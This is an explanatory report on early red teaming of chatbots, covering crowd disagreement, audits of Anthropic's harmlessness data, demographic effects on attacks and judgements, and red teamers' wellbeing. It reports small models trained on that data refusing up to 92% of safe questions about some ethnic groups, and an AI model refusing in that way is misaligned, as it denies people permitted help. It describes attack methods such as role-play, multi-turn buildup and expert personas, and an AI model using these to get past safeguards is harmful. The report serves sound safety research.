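The reviewers agreed with one another slightly more than with the attacker. The attacker knew what they were trying to achieve, and may have called a reply a success because it matched the plan or a failure because they had hoped for worse. The reviewers saw only the conversation. They could also discuss examples in a shared Slack channel, which may have made their standards more alike without making them more accurate.

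The 63% figure measures agreement on which of two replies was better, and it covers helpfulness as well as harm. Chance would give 50%, so the figure is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.26. This is low, especially since Bai and colleagues had already dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. They suspected that the sample of about 320 was unusually difficult, because their preference model also scored several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set.

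Some disagreements are about facts. If two reviewers differ on whether instructions for making a drug would work, a chemist could settle the question. Other disagreements come from differences in values or experience. One person may think an attack succeeded because the chatbot told a sexist joke, while another thinks its immediate apology makes up for the joke. People may also disagree about whether a cruel insult is worse than polite advice on burglary, and no expert can settle that question.

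A single agreement score doesn't show whether reviewers disagreed out of ignorance or because they held different views. A developer could learn more by showing them some of the same conversations a few weeks later. If they often contradicted their earlier answers, much of the disagreement would be noise. If they gave the same answers, the disagreement would more likely reflect settled views, and experts could check the cases that depended on facts.

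Another approach is to keep only the cases on which people agree. For *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic tested models on 500 comparisons in which four crowdworkers had independently chosen the same reply as more harmful. Four workers will all agree about 81% of the time if 95% of workers would choose the same reply, but about 25% of the time if only 70% would.

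The resulting test is cleaner, but most of its cases are easy. Like Meta's test, it also tends to exclude replies that offend mainly one group.

### What later audits found

Anthropic published the workers' choices as well as the attacks. These choices form the "harmless" part of its Helpful and Harmless dataset, which marks the less harmful reply in each pair as preferred.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined these preferred replies in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 conversations in the harmless part. Only 11.8% of the preferred replies were acceptable, meaning the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The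 remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

The researchers labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so other people might have categorised some replies differently. But acceptable replies were so rare that moderate labelling errors would not change the overall finding.

A preference model can learn from a ranking even when both replies are bad, so a bad preferred reply is not necessarily a mistake in the data. It becomes a problem when someone treats it as an example of a good answer. Chehbouni and colleagues did this in their own experiments. Following an established method, they first trained models to imitate the preferred replies and then used the comparisons. Some of the faults they found may therefore come from this method as well as from the workers' choices.

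The same researchers used software to sort the workers' prompts into ten topics: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant material. Theft, drugs and pranks each formed a group, though none is among Anthropic's five most common tags. The irrelevant group included questions such as whether time flows only forward. Some workers apparently considered silly or odd questions harmful enough, while others asked about violent crimes. The dataset has no labels for severity.

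*SEAL* (2024), another audit, found much less harm, rating 94% of the preferred replies and 90% of the rejected ones as harmless. Much of the difference arises because *SEAL* also covers the helpfulness data, which makes up about 73% of the dataset. If 43.7% of the preferred replies in the remaining 27% were harmful, and none of the others were, about 12% of all preferred replies would be harmful. *SEAL*'s figure is about 6%, so the two audits probably also defined harm differently.

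*SEAL* also offers some evidence that the workers tended to prefer the less harmful replies. It classed 2.4% of rejected replies as discriminatory, compared with 1.3% of preferred ones. The figures for breaches of privacy were 1.2% and 0.6%.

### A side effect of testing for prejudice

Because so many of the workers' attempts involved discrimination, some groups appeared mainly in hostile conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpful part. A model trained on this data could learn to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of danger.

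To test this, the researchers trained three older models that had received no extensive safety training. They used the helpful data alone, the full dataset, and a version that left out prompts containing any of 50 words for groups of people. They then gave each model safe and unsafe requests. Each cell below shows the share of safe requests refused, followed by the share of unsafe requests refused.

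| Model | Helpful data only | Full dataset | Group words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 34% / 61% | 23% / 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16% / 44% | 17% / 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26% / 63% | 21% / 59% |

Training on the full dataset made the models refuse many more unsafe requests, but also many more safe ones. When the researchers changed only the group mentioned in safe questions, GPT-2 refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older".

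Removing the prompts that named groups reduced these refusals for almost every group, which supports the researchers' explanation. But it also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe requests, so deleting the prompts was not a good remedy. A developer could instead add ordinary, friendly conversations about the same groups.

The refusal rates are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Some of the replies they counted may have been apologies for not understanding, which were common among the dataset's preferred replies. The models were also small and old, and a larger model might learn to tell insults from innocent questions more reliably.

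### How gaps persist when others reuse the data

Anthropic warned in the dataset's documentation that the attacks did not cover all possible harms. Even so, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, by late 2024 more than 1,000 papers had cited the Helpful and Harmless dataset and developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cited Bai and colleagues and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare training methods or cited the work as background. Researchers who only want to compare how well methods learn human preferences have little reason to ask which harms those preferences leave out.

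About half of the surveyed papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often treating it as an unavoidable result of making models safe. Some trade-off is real, because a chatbot must either explain how to kill someone or refuse. But refusing an innocent question because it mentions Hispanic people doesn't make anyone safer. Researchers who attribute every refusal to the trade-off may never look for faults in the training data.

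Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, ten had reused existing datasets, and they usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One had chosen a dataset because earlier papers used it, which made the comparison with those papers fair. Fair comparison is a sensible reason to reuse a dataset, but it also gives researchers an incentive to keep the same gaps.

Others noticed faults in the datasets. Two complained that popular datasets contained many rewordings of the same request, and one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. These examples concern newer datasets, and the people who agreed to an interview may not be typical. But one practitioner had used a classifier from Meta's project to decide which chatbot replies were offensive, and said his work had inherited its definition of toxicity. Later research was therefore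 still using the judgements of Meta's American crowdworkers in 2020 to determine what counted as a successful attack.

Automated red teaming can make such a gap harder to see. One language model writes attacks, another answers them, and a classifier flags answers as harmful. Researchers then study the attacks that produced the flagged answers or use them to generate more. If the classifier was trained only on offensive language, it may miss a polite answer that helps with a crime, and the researchers will record a successful attack as a failure. Feffer and colleagues raise this concern about classifiers trained on Meta's conversations, which cover only certain kinds of offensive reply. Running more attacks does not solve the problem, because the same classifier checks every answer.

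Reuse can also narrow the methods of attack. Of the 22 practitioners, 19 worked with single messages rather than whole conversations. Anthropic's and Meta's workers could build up to a harmful request over several messages, and a researcher who copies only their opening lines loses that buildup.

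## Would a different group of people have found different harms?

A different group would probably have found different harms, but nobody tested this on the early red teams. Later studies show fairly clearly that people's backgrounds affect which replies they judge harmful. There is much less evidence that background affects how often their attacks succeed, and very little on whether people from different backgrounds would look for different harms.

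### What Anthropic's data can show

Ganguli and colleagues surveyed workers' demographics anonymously, so nobody can match an attack to its author's background. The text of the attacks can't reliably show it either, because Anthropic warned workers not to include their own personal information, and a worker who claims in an attack to be a nurse or a Muslim may have made it up.

The released data include a number identifying the worker who wrote each attack, so a researcher could split the workers into two random halves and compare what they tried. If each half tried kinds of harm that the other missed, the results depended heavily on which individuals took part. If both halves tried similar harms, recruiting more people from the same pool would probably have added little. Neither result would show what people from a different pool would have tried.

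The platform labels in the data are less useful, because only 17 workers came from Upwork, and Anthropic paid those workers by the hour. If their attacks differed from other workers' attacks, the cause could as easily be how they were paid as who they were.

### Workers differed in skill, but the ranking of chatbots held

To check that a few skilled workers had not distorted their comparison of chatbots, Anthropic's researchers used a linear mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of each chatbot from the effect of each person. In simplified form, it is

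y = μₘ + βh + γp + u_w + ε.

- y is the result of one attack, such as the worker's rating of its success from 0 to 4.
- μₘ is the average result for chatbot m. Each of the 12 chatbots (four types in three sizes) has its own average.
- h is a score for how harmless the worker's written plan sounded, and β is the effect of that score.
- p is 1 for an MTurk worker and 0 for an Upwork worker, and γ is the difference between the platforms.
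- u_w is worker w's personal baseline, meaning how much better or worse that worker does than average.
- ε is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

When a skilled attacker gets one chatbot unusually often, the mixed-effects model attributes much of the success to the attacker (u_w), which gives a fairer estimate of the chatbot's own average (μₘ).

The method is also cautious about people who made few attacks. It pulls each worker's estimated baseline towards the average, and in the simplest case the worker's own results get a weight of

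n / (n + σ²/τ²),

where n is the number of attacks, σ² is the variance between one worker's attacks, and τ² is the variance between workers. If σ² were ten times τ², a worker with five attacks would get a weight of 33%, and one with 620 attacks would get 98%. This prevents somebody who was lucky a few times from appearing to be an expert.

Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective at attacking the chatbots, but the main results held after they allowed for this. The chatbots that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, and the RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they got larger. Showing a chatbot 14 examples of good behaviour made little difference.

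"Effective" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers estimated skill from the lowest score the preference model gave any of the chatbot's replies in a conversation. They had trained that model on the crowd's choices, so a worker who drew out a kind of harm the crowd rarely recognised could look unskilled. The control for harmful intentions had a similar weakness, because the researchers used the preference model to score people's plans when it had been trained to score chatbots' replies.

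The analysis supports comparing chatbots only on the kinds of attack these workers tried, because there is no data on the others. It also gives each worker a single baseline, so a worker who is good at getting a chatbot to produce insults but bad at getting it to help with fraud can look the same as one with the opposite strengths.

A different crowd could have ranked the models differently. Suppose chatbot A fails in 10% of attempts to get insults and 40% of attempts to get malicious code, while chatbot B fails in 20% of both. A team that devotes 90% of its attacks to insults will see A fail 13% of the time and B 20%, and conclude that A is safer. A team that splits its attacks equally will see A fail 25% of the time and B 20%, and conclude that B is safer. Anthropic's staff had found that role-play worked on the RLHF model, so a crowd that used role-play often might have judged that model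 less favourably.

### Do people attack their own group more effectively?

*STAR*, a 2024 DeepMind study, examined one version of this question. That January, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed chatbot and tried to make it break safety rules. A program generated the instructions for each conversation, randomly choosing the rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, it also chose a target group by race, gender or both, such as Black women.

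The researchers planned for members of the target group to make half of the attacks on that group and for outsiders to make the rest. They could do this because participants had described themselves in a voluntary questionnaire, and the researchers linked the answers to each participant's work. About 90% of participants gave their details, so Anthropic could probably have asked its workers for the same link, although some might have refused.

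In the table below, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if group membership made no difference.

| Measure | Members of the target group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Judgements that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
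| Judgements that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Judgements that it broke the assigned rule, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The two differences in attacking success point in opposite directions and neither is statistically significant, but this does not show that the groups were equally good. Working back from the p-values, the data are compatible with members being anywhere from about 1 percentage point worse to 13 points better at getting the model to break any rule, and from about 9 points worse to 3 points better for the assigned rule. These ranges treat every attack as independent, but each person made about 37 on average, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

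DeepMind's researchers had expected people to be more familiar with the stereotypes about their own group, and therefore to write attacks closer to those of real malicious users. Success rates do not test this expectation, because members and outsiders could succeed equally often while drawing out different stereotypes, some common in real life and others rare.

DeepMind also told each participant which rule to break and which group to target, so the experiment leaves out the choice that mattered most at Anthropic, which was what to attack. An outsider who would never have thought of testing for stereotypes about Asian women had to do it anyway. The experiment therefore tests how well people carry out an assigned attack, whereas the gaps in Anthropic's data came largely from attacks that nobody chose to make.

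### Background and the judgement of harm

The evidence is stronger when people judge existing conversations. As the last rows of the table show, people were more likely to say that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule when the conversation concerned their own group. For stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *STAR* reports a combined figure for outsiders of 30% in its text but 38% or 39% in its tables, so the real gap was probably about six or seven points instead of 15.

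The two groups mostly judged different conversations. Members alone judged 59% of the conversations, outsiders alone judged 24%, and both judged 17%, so part of the gap could come from the conversations themselves. The written explanations suggest that the groups also noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they were more likely to call a conversation acceptable because of a disclaimer.

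For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) at Google had everyone judge the same 350 conversations, so that differences between people's answers could not be due to differences between the conversations. The conversations came from the collection Google had used for LaMDA. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across four ethnic groups and three age groups, and had each person answer 16 safety questions about every conversation. They then removed 19 people whose work looked careless, leaving 104.

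Aroyo and colleagues found much more disagreement among raters than developers usually see when they use a few similar people, and concluded that some demographic characteristics affect judgements of safety more than others. In a study they cite by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues, African American and LGBTQ raters rated toxic language significantly differently from people in neither group.

Some of the disagreement in the Google study was probably noise. The researchers tried to reduce the noise by removing people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This was reasonable, but it could also have removed someone who sincerely thought all the conversations were safe.

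Expertise also affected which conversations people judged unsafe. Google's safety specialists disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the specialist said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in only 4% it was the reverse. The specialists helped write the company's safety guidelines, so they may have applied the rules more strictly without being better judges of what would hurt people.

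Every conversation in this study came from the people who had already attacked LaMDA, so the study shows how other people would have judged those attacks, but not which attacks they would have made themselves.

At Anthropic, workers' judgments affected their attacks, because they continued the conversation from whichever of two replies they thought worse. Suppose one reply contained a veiled stereotype and the other a mild swear word. A worker who recognised the stereotype could pursue it in the next message, while one who missed it would probably choose the reply with the swear word and take the conversation somewhere else. A crowd that judged differently could therefore have found different harms, even with the same opening messages.

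### Lived experience

A small South Korean study shows how a different group might find different harms. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than people from prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts (63%) successful and another 14 ambiguous.

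Participants based attacks on their own experiences or those of people they knew. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents in a wealthy district wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he had the chatbot play such a parent. Others noticed when a reply made them feel the way a real insult had, and used that feeling to decide what to ask next.

A crowd of Americans would be very unlikely to think of this prejudice, let alone know how parents in Seoul express it. To that extent, the study is good evidence that only particular people would find some harms. But the researchers chose the subject, and an outsider given the same subject and a page of background might also have done well. Participants thought outsiders would struggle, but Kim and colleagues didn't recruit any for comparison.

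The success rate also depends on both how well participants drew out harmful replies and what they judged to be harmful. Participants rated their own attempts, and often counted a reply as harmful if it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. An outsider might have called the same reply accurate. People who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), which could mean either that they were better at attacking the model or that they counted more replies as harmful.

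### Can a program imitate different people?

Recruiting people from many backgrounds is slow, so researchers have tried giving an automated attacker a persona, a short description of an imaginary person. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as different people might phrase them. Some personas were experts with a motive for attacking the chatbot, and others were ordinary users with details such as age, religion and home city. The table gives averages across six chatbots. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the requests share fewer words.

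| Personas | Successful attacks | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Ordinary users, written by the program | 16.0% | 0.670 |
| Experts, written by the program | 22.3% | 0.632 |

Personas of ordinary users made the requests more varied but hardly more successful, while expert personas did more to increase success. Deng and colleagues suggest that details of a person's life supply new settings and vocabulary, and that a motive and relevant skills help to get past a chatbot's defences.

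This fits the idea that everyday variety and skill in attacking are separate qualities, and that a red team needs both. But the program started from an existing list of harmful requests, and a request can be completely reworded without changing its meaning. Deng and colleagues also warn that personas fall far short of real experience and can be stereotypical. A language model asked to imitate a religious grandmother will draw on what people have written about religious grandmothers, which may leave out what a real one would have noticed.

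The researchers then asked 11 people who test AI systems for a living to write their own personas. Ten of them wrote about themselves at least once. When they did, they were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than when they wrote about an invented character. If this holds more widely, asking people to attack a chatbot as themselves could produce milder attacks, even when they were recruited for their own experience.

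### Comparing one crowd with another

DeepMind's researchers also compared the subjects of Anthropic's attacks with those from a public contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in August 2023. They added conversations that ordinary users of another chatbot had flagged because the chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, used a program to sort them into 20 groups by similarity, and named the groups by hand. The table shows some of the largest differences, as shares of each source's conversations.

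| Subject | Anthropic's workers | DEF CON contestants | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | Below 1% |
| Creative writing and sexual content | 16% | 2% | 5% |
| Passwords and account security | Below 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Mathematics | Below 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | Below 1% | Below 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | Below 1% | Below 1% | 13% |

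People at a hacking conference tried to get passwords from chatbots, which MTurk workers mostly did not do. The two groups also had different chatbots and tasks, and took part at different times, so who they were may not explain the difference. Users flagged different subjects from those either group tried, partly because users can flag a reply for being useless as well as harmful.

Changing only the instructions can change the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's and Meta's, and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. They gave each version to the same automated attacker, which used it to make 100 attacks on each of five chatbots, or 22,500 attacks in all.

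The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. It also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. No people took part, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to crowdworkers. But DeepMind's earlier experiment with Sparrow had shown that people also attack differently when their instructions change. Comparing two crowds that were given different instructions therefore cannot reveal much about the effect of background.

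A fair test would give groups from different populations the same chatbot, instructions, pay and time, and let them choose their own targets. A single mixed panel would judge every conversation without knowing who wrote it. Researchers could compare how many distinct kinds of harm each group found in, say, 1,000 attacks. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

### Opening red teaming to the public

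Some organisations have responded to the narrowness of early red teams by inviting almost anybody to take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised with government partners in late 2024.

The largest of these red-teaming exercises was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give dangerous food advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person. In a third exercise, with Singapore's government, participants looked for cultural bias in nine countries and several languages.

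Kennedy and colleagues argue that exercises like these draw on the diversity of a whole country and improve understanding of local norms. The argument is most convincing for language, because people cannot properly test a chatbot in a language they do not speak. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that members of the public may discover unusual uses that specialists would not expect, and presents public red teaming as an addition to expert testing.

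But the three exercises are weak evidence that a broader crowd finds different harms. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, do not compare their participants' findings with those of a company's own team or a group of crowdworkers testing the same systems. The organisers also chose the scenarios, so participants in the American exercise had little reason to look for harms unrelated to food, travel or television. An open invitation also does not guarantee a representative group. People who volunteer to break an AI system in their spare time are probably more interested in technology than most, and choosing the highest scorers for the next round selects for skill.

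### Expertise and influence

Recruiting a wider range of people does not by itself supply the specialist knowledge needed to judge, for example, instructions for making a weapon. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals testing healthcare systems found clinical risks that technical teams had missed. In *STAR*, DeepMind assigned work by both expertise and demographic group, giving medical conversations to medical professionals, claims about public affairs to fact-checkers, and attacks on a demographic group mostly to members of that group.

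Recruits may also have little influence over what happens to their findings. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research showing that developers often consult users or advocacy groups about AI systems without giving them power over decisions. Employees who raise such concerns may not have much power either. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming within organisations, cites research that found AI ethics duties were treated as low-status "chores" and often fell to women and other underrepresented staff.

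DeepMind gave members of the affected groups more say than most developers did. When two of them strongly disagreed about a conversation, the researchers showed both people's reasons to a third member of the same group, who also judged the conversation. This prevented outsiders from outvoting them. But participants could judge only whether the chatbot had broken rules the company had already written. The Korean participants objected to replies that presented discrimination as something they simply had to overcome. If a company's rules prohibit only the promotion of prejudice, its records may list such replies as safe, even if everyone who judged them belonged to the group concerned.

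## Did the work distress the people who did it?

The work distressed some crowdworkers, but nobody knows how many or how badly. Anthropic and DeepMind both reported in 2022 that their workers had coped well. But Anthropic's published figures come from people who read attacks rather than wrote them, and many of DeepMind's probably come from people who saw nothing harmful. In later interviews, professional red teamers described guilt, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep, though most of them had done the work for much longer than the early crowdworkers.

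### Anthropic's survey of its reviewers

Ganguli and colleagues write that they learned through "surveys and informal feedback" that red team members enjoyed the task and felt no significant negative emotions. The only survey they publish covers a separate review task, in which Upwork freelancers read and rated attacks others had written. It produced 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The paper offers only informal feedback for the 307 MTurk workers, who made up about 95% of the red team.

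Anthropic asked the reviewers to rate how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). It took the list from a short version of PANAS, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure mood.

| Negative feeling | Average | Positive feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | 0.31 | Attentive | 1.73 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 | Active | 1.33 |
| Nervous | 0.24 | Alert | 1.02 |
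| Afraid | 0.24 | Determined | 0.98 |
| Hostile | 0.16 | Inspired | 0.92 |

These averages make it unlikely that most reviewers were badly distressed, but they are weaker evidence that anyone enjoyed the work, because enjoyment was not on the list and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. A person reading something unpleasant with care would also feel attentive and alert. The evidence of enjoyment comes from comments, such as one reviewer's "These tasks are so fun, thank you :)".

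A low average can also include a few bad experiences. With 49 responses, an average of 0.31 means the "upset" ratings added up to about 15. Anthropic did not publish the spread of ratings, so that total could reflect fifteen people feeling slightly upset, or three ratings of 4 and one of 3, with everybody else at 0.

The timing of the survey probably left out the people who disliked the work most. Anthropic at first sent it after every 100 conversations, so a freelancer who quit after 50 would not have received it. The researchers sent it by hand over Slack, which made the responses irregular. On the original schedule, the 3,000 readings in the published sample (three for each of 1,000 conversations) would have produced only 30 surveys, so some of the 49 responses must have come at other times or from other work. Anthropic removed names from the responses, but in a group this small, some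 freelancers may still have hesitated to complain to a client they spoke to every day.

Anthropic considered reviewers to be at greater risk than attackers, because reviewers read harmful conversations that they had played no part in. Even if reading these conversations didn't distress the reviewers, the attackers may still have felt bad about what they wrote, for example after an hour of typing racist provocations. Anthropic published no figures on whether its attackers felt ashamed.

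The reassuring claim has since spread. In the dataset's documentation, Anthropic cites the review survey as evidence of positive reactions to "involvement in the creation of the dataset", a phrase readers could easily take to include the attackers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teamers need much better mental health support, but they too write that red teamers in Anthropic's study felt positively about their tasks.

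### DeepMind's surveys of attackers and raters

DeepMind questioned the attackers themselves, so its evidence is more direct. After each task that involved a harm rule, Glaese and colleagues asked participants how much exposure to harmful language had negatively affected their wellbeing, compared with similar tasks without such language. Participants could answer "much more", "somewhat more", "about the same" or "less", or say that they did not think they had encountered any.

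In 12 of the 533 surveys completed after adversarial probing (2.3%), workers said the task had a worse effect on them than similar work. Workers said the same in 13 of the 209 surveys (6.2%) completed after the rating task, in which people read finished conversations and judged whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

DeepMind ran two pilots of the probing task, with 120 people in total, and 106 of them chose the option to report that they had met no harmful language. Of the other 14, seven reported about the same effect as from similar work, and seven reported a smaller one. DeepMind went ahead on the strength of these results, but they are hard to interpret because only 14 people had reported on the effect of harmful language. Even if one exposed person in ten reacted badly, a group of 14 would contain no such person about 23% of the time.

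Glaese and colleagues do not report how many of the 533 later surveys came from people who had encountered harmful language. The next table illustrates how much this matters, assuming that everyone who reported a worse effect had encountered some.

| Share of surveys from exposed participants (assumed) | Number of surveys | Share of these reporting a worse effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 533 | 2.3% |
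| 50% | About 267 | 4.5% |
| 25% | About 133 | 9% |
| 11.7%, as in the pilots | About 62 | 19% |

The last row is an illustration, not an estimate. DeepMind began with strict limits on how many examples it collected for each harm and raised them only if participants did not report an effect on their wellbeing, so exposure may have risen after the pilots. But the true figure for exposed participants was very probably above 2.3%. Most attacks failed, and DeepMind's "harm" rules banned threats and sexual aggression but also behavior unlikely to upset participants, such as claiming to have a body or holding opinions.

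The 533 is also a count of surveys rather than people, so someone who found the work upsetting and left might appear once, while someone who was comfortable with it and kept working could appear many times. Glaese and colleagues write that they saw no substantial effect on wellbeing "for most harm rules", but they publish no breakdown showing which rules were the exceptions.

Raters reported a worse effect more often than attackers did. This may be because more raters encountered harmful language, which is a simpler explanation than reading being harder than writing. An attacker could fail and see nothing unpleasant, while raters read whatever attackers had written and drawn out of the model. Raters also saw a conversation before deciding whether to skip it.

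In their comments, some attackers expressed unease about what they had written, which DeepMind's question about exposure to language did not cover. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and asked the researchers to note that these were not their beliefs. DeepMind then changed the instructions to say it understood that conversations might not reflect participants' beliefs. Another person said that merely considering a topic could be upsetting, even with the option to skip it. Two raters skipped a conversation about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable, and one found a conversation about suicide sensitive.

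### Why an earlier DeepMind study found 62%

DeepMind had obtained a very different result a year earlier in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl and colleagues, 2021), for which people read short passages completed by a language model and rated how toxic the model's part was. Based on each person's most negative answer, 62.3% said the task had harmed their wellbeing more than similar work without toxic language (30.2% said "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more"). Another 26.4% reported about the same effect, and 11.3% reported less. These percentages are consistent with a group of 53 people.

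Glaese and colleagues found the difference between the two studies surprising. They suggest that mixing harmful and harmless rules, and letting people skip tasks, may have protected Sparrow's participants, but they did not test this. They also warn that the studies differed too much to compare directly.

One difference is the way the researchers counted. Welbl and colleagues repeated their question roughly every two and three-quarter hours of work and kept each person's worst answer, while the Sparrow figure is a share of all surveys. If a person has probability *p* of reporting a worse effect on any one survey, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such report in *n* surveys is

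1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 2.3%, ten surveys give a chance of about 21%. Reaching 62% would take more than 40 surveys, or over 100 hours of work at the 2021 study's pace. The counting method therefore explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

Exposure to abusive text probably explains much of the rest. In the 2021 study, the researchers added passages that software had scored as likely to be toxic, up to 30%. Some of those scores were false alarms, but anyone who rated hundreds of passages would have read some real abuse. The answer options the researchers list also did not include one for people who had read no abuse.

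Anthropic's most prolific attackers were in some ways more like these readers than like Sparrow's participants. They averaged about 620 attacks each, or roughly 5,000 chatbot replies at four rounds per attack and two replies per round. Workers rated only about 35% of attacks as successful, so many of the replies were harmless, but the most prolific attackers still read a lot of harmful text that they had provoked. Unlike the readers in the 2021 study, they could choose the subject.

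Redwood Research's published account details its contractors' accuracy and speed but includes no survey of how the work affected them, so it is unclear whether repeatedly reading about people getting hurt had any effect. Any effect would have fallen mostly on the few contractors who supplied nearly all the labels.

### How writing an attack differs from reading one

Red teamers have to think up and type cruel messages, whereas content moderators read and remove them. Red teamers then choose the worse of two replies and push for something worse still. Gillespie and colleagues describe them taking on the persona of a harasser, a trafficker or a racist, planning what that person would do, and then judging the result. One red teamer they quote proposed "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the job.

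Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks. They base their argument largely on moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Taking part gives people more to blame themselves for than watching does. According to a related theory, people suffer when they no longer see themselves as the person they think they ought to be.

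The paper presents no new data on red teamers, so its case depends on comparisons with other kinds of work, some of them distant. American veterans who had killed in war reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence they had experienced. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. These findings support the idea that taking part can be worse than watching, but killing a person or an animal is very different from typing an insult to a computer program.

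In a virtual reality experiment, Mel Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. The participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. The response was weaker when she communicated only through text, which is how the early red teamers interacted with chatbots. Knowing that something is artificial therefore does not fully prevent discomfort at the time, though the experiment does not show that the discomfort lasts.

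Role-play may also blur the line between the character and the person playing it. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical students and then developed similar symptoms in daily life. They also describe actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. These reports show that such reactions happen, but not how common they are. Most attacks on Anthropic's chatbots took a few minutes, and many, such as asking for an insult beginning with B, did not require the worker to play a character.

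Writing attacks could be easier for some people than moderating content. An attacker picks the subject, knows roughly what is coming and can stop, while a moderator doesn't have that control. Outwitting a machine can also be fun, and Ganguli and colleagues report that red team members felt motivated by the goal of making AI less harmful. Someone could enjoy the puzzle, believe in the purpose and still dislike rereading what they had typed, so a survey should cover both enjoyment and distress.

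To separate the effects of writing attacks from those of reading them, a developer could randomly assign volunteers to write attacks, read other people's, or do a neutral task, then question all three groups some weeks later. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind made such a comparison.

### What later red teamers reported

Research on red teamers themselves started late. Zhang, Shaw and colleagues wrote in a 2024 proposal for an academic workshop, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, that few studies, if any, had investigated red teaming and that non-disclosure agreements often concealed it.

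The most detailed evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who moderate content, label data or red team AI systems. The researchers surveyed 67 of these workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming, and most of them also did other content work. The researchers found participants through technology companies, their suppliers and personal referrals, so the sample is not representative.

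One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked, then sharing that language with the team. The researchers connect this kind of work with moral injury. They also found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Anthropic's workers rated how well their attacks succeeded, so a worker who gave an attack 4 out of 4 could also have had reason to feel guilty about it.

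Another red teamer preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts, because it reassured them that "I didn't come up with this". They still sent the prompts and read the answers, so the relief came from not having invented the prompts. This is some of the clearest evidence that authorship affects how distressing the work is. It also suggests a trade-off for developers, since Anthropic hired a crowd to get people's own ideas.

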